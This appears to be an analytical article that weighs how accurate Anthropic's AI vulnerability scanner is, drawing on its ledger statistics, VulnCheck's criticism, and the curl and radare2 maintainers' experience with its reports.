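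According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as true positives, so "real" has a broad meaning here. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because it lies outside the project's threat model. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the model describes an actual defect, but not of how often the defect is new or the maintainer considers it a vulnerability.

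The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are less damaging than VulnCheck suggests. An entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of these entries rose from two in September to 1,670 in November (VulnCheck's text also gives 1,654). Anthropic says it found many of the repeats before the November update, marked them and stopped counting them among its reports. VulnCheck instead attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The duplicates show that the earlier totals were too high, but they are not evidence about whether the bugs were real.

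Withdrawals are a mixture. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also when an edit to the description produces a new hash. Suppose that all 419 were mistakes, and that the firms had confirmed every one of them. The rate would then be

$$\frac{6{,}009 - 419}{6{,}376} \approx 88\%$$

This assumption is pessimistic, since some withdrawals only corrected the paperwork, and the result is still high. VulnCheck has a stronger case when it complains that the headline number provides little information about the unreviewed majority.

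Before launching OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. So 99% were real, but only 88% were both real and worth a new report. The 99% includes the 11 duplicates, some of which may be flaws the model could have read about.

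### Why so few recorded fixes

VulnCheck compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a fix rate of about 0.6%. Maintainers had no chance to fix most of those findings, because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to anyone. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the review process. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

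The number of fixes is also uncertain. The ledger has 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched findings. Garrity criticised a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421, and the discrepancy casts some doubt on the record-keeping. However, VulnCheck's own tracking found 442 CVE records that it credits to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE record shows that an authorised organisation accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, though it doesn't prove that a patch exists.

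The 629 patches amount to about 12% of the 5,087 reports, up from 6% in May, when Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. SecurityWeek quoted the company at the time as explaining that some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the fixes itself and probably misses some. Anthropic also admitted that its reports were adding to the workload of people who were already overworked.

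That load is easy to see at curl. Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. During that month a perfect report would have produced no fix. Since late October they have also asked people to submit minor vulnerabilities in public, hoping that others will help with the work. (For evaluators this has a side effect, because these cases become possible training data even before the repair.)

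Whether a finding gets fixed therefore depends heavily on how much time maintainers have, so the lack of a patch is not evidence of a false alarm. A patched finding is still stronger evidence of a real flaw than an unpatched one, because a developer who changes the code has accepted that something was wrong with it.

### curl and radare2

OSS Scanner sends its reports without human review, so the projects that signed up can judge its unfiltered accuracy. Two of them have published detailed accounts that seem to contradict each other.

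On 5 November, the curl project received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic, whose system had rated one medium and the rest low. Four days later, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. The maintainers had decided 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six and had yet to assess nine. Stenberg later reported the maintainers' initial verdict on all 45, which they may still revise if somebody objects. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

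*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports that the maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking compiled programs apart, received in late October. The reports came with test inputs, crash logs and explanations. The maintainer tested all of them and found no false positives, although the project had already been through years of fuzzing and static analysis.

| | curl | radare2 |
|---|---|---|
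| Reports | 45 | 372 |
| Described a real problem | 41 (91%) | All, by the maintainer's account |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 5 (11%) | No separate count |
| Repaired when the maintainer wrote | 30 | About 200 |

Much of the contradiction disappears when both projects' reports are judged by the same standard. pancake counts a report as a false positive if it doesn't reproduce. By that standard, curl's reports were about 91% accurate, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers found. With only 45 reports, the true rate for curl could be anywhere from about 79% to 97%. This is useful evidence about the unreviewed candidates, because curl's reports had not passed human review and none was rated high severity. At least in this project, the system's less severe findings were nearly always real bugs too.

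The 11% instead measures whether the bug matters for security. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reports were "just a bug", compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Many reports also described unusual sequences of operations that no user had ever run into.

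The type of software probably also matters. People use radare2 to open files they don't trust, so a file that corrupts radare2's memory is clearly a security problem. curl is a library that other programs control, so a bug that only an unusual program can trigger is less of a threat. curl had also been searched more thoroughly. By May 2026, several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably to a dozen or more CVE records.

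In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a more serious flaw in curl than those in the November batch. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free in curl's upload code. curl's team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The team had published only two other vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021. An earlier, less successful search with Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl. According to Garrity, one was genuine, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

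Other maintainers describe the same change in quality. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec's publication that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Maintainers now complain about the number and length of reports, and about the proposed patches. In radare2, these patches often treated the symptom and left similar bugs in nearby code.

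### Flaws that nobody counted

Reports on real software include the vulnerabilities found and the false alarms, but not the vulnerabilities missed. Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of vulnerabilities in the code, which nobody knows for real software. A scanner that reports 372 real bugs may have found nearly all the vulnerabilities in the code or a small fraction of them.

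The radare2 account suggests that the scanner missed many bugs. The maintainer used other models to look for the same patterns elsewhere in the code, and following up one report could uncover four more bugs. The 372 reports led to about 1,500 findings, though these include duplicates and problems that would require a redesign. Earlier in the year, pancake had also fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found in radare2. Unless most of the 372 bugs were in newer code, the OpenAI search missed many of them. This doesn't show that Anthropic's system is better, since a second OpenAI search might also have found new bugs.

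A successful run also doesn't show how many other runs failed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD during a run that cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and couldn't know beforehand which would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. A single run would most likely have missed the 27-year-old flaw.

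Evaluators could estimate how many vulnerabilities a model misses by comparing its findings with later reports. They would scan a fixed version of a program and publish hashes of all the findings, to prove that the model's answers came first. They would then collect the vulnerabilities that other people report in that version over the following year. The share that the scan had already found would be an estimate of the model's detection rate. It would probably be too high, because people tend to find the easier flaws and many of them now search with similar models.

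### The model and the system around it

Anthropic's searches used a plain one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability in the program, so it was zero-shot in the sense used for the benchmarks. The rest of the set-up was much more elaborate. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents then searched the most promising files. Each agent could run the program, add debugging code and try again. Finally, another copy of the model judged whether each report was "real and interesting".

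These steps can turn poor judgements into excellent reports. Take 1,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model that flags 90% of the vulnerable ones and half of the safe ones after reading them. Suppose that it then tests each suspicion by running the program, and manages to reproduce 15 of the real flaws and none of the false ones:

| | After reading the code | After running the program |
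|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 18 | 15 |
| False alarms | 490 | 0 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could flag most repaired functions in a pair benchmark as vulnerable and still send maintainers reports that are almost all real bugs. The maintainers' good experience is therefore not evidence that the same model's yes-or-no verdicts are reliable. The poor benchmark results also don't cast doubt on the reported bugs, because those were confirmed by running the program. For flaws that don't cause a crash, the test is harder to build, and the accuracy of the reports depends more on the model's judgement.

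The radare2 developer gives much of the credit for the results to Anthropic's private software, which builds the program with a memory checker, produces the test inputs and verifies the findings. The developer also thinks the instructions submitted with the application, written with the help of GPT-6.1, pointed the scanner at obscure parts of the code.

Results still depend heavily on the model. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. All three models were tested on the same projects, so most of the difference probably comes from the model. Measuring what the tools contribute would require giving one model the same files with and without the ability to run the program.
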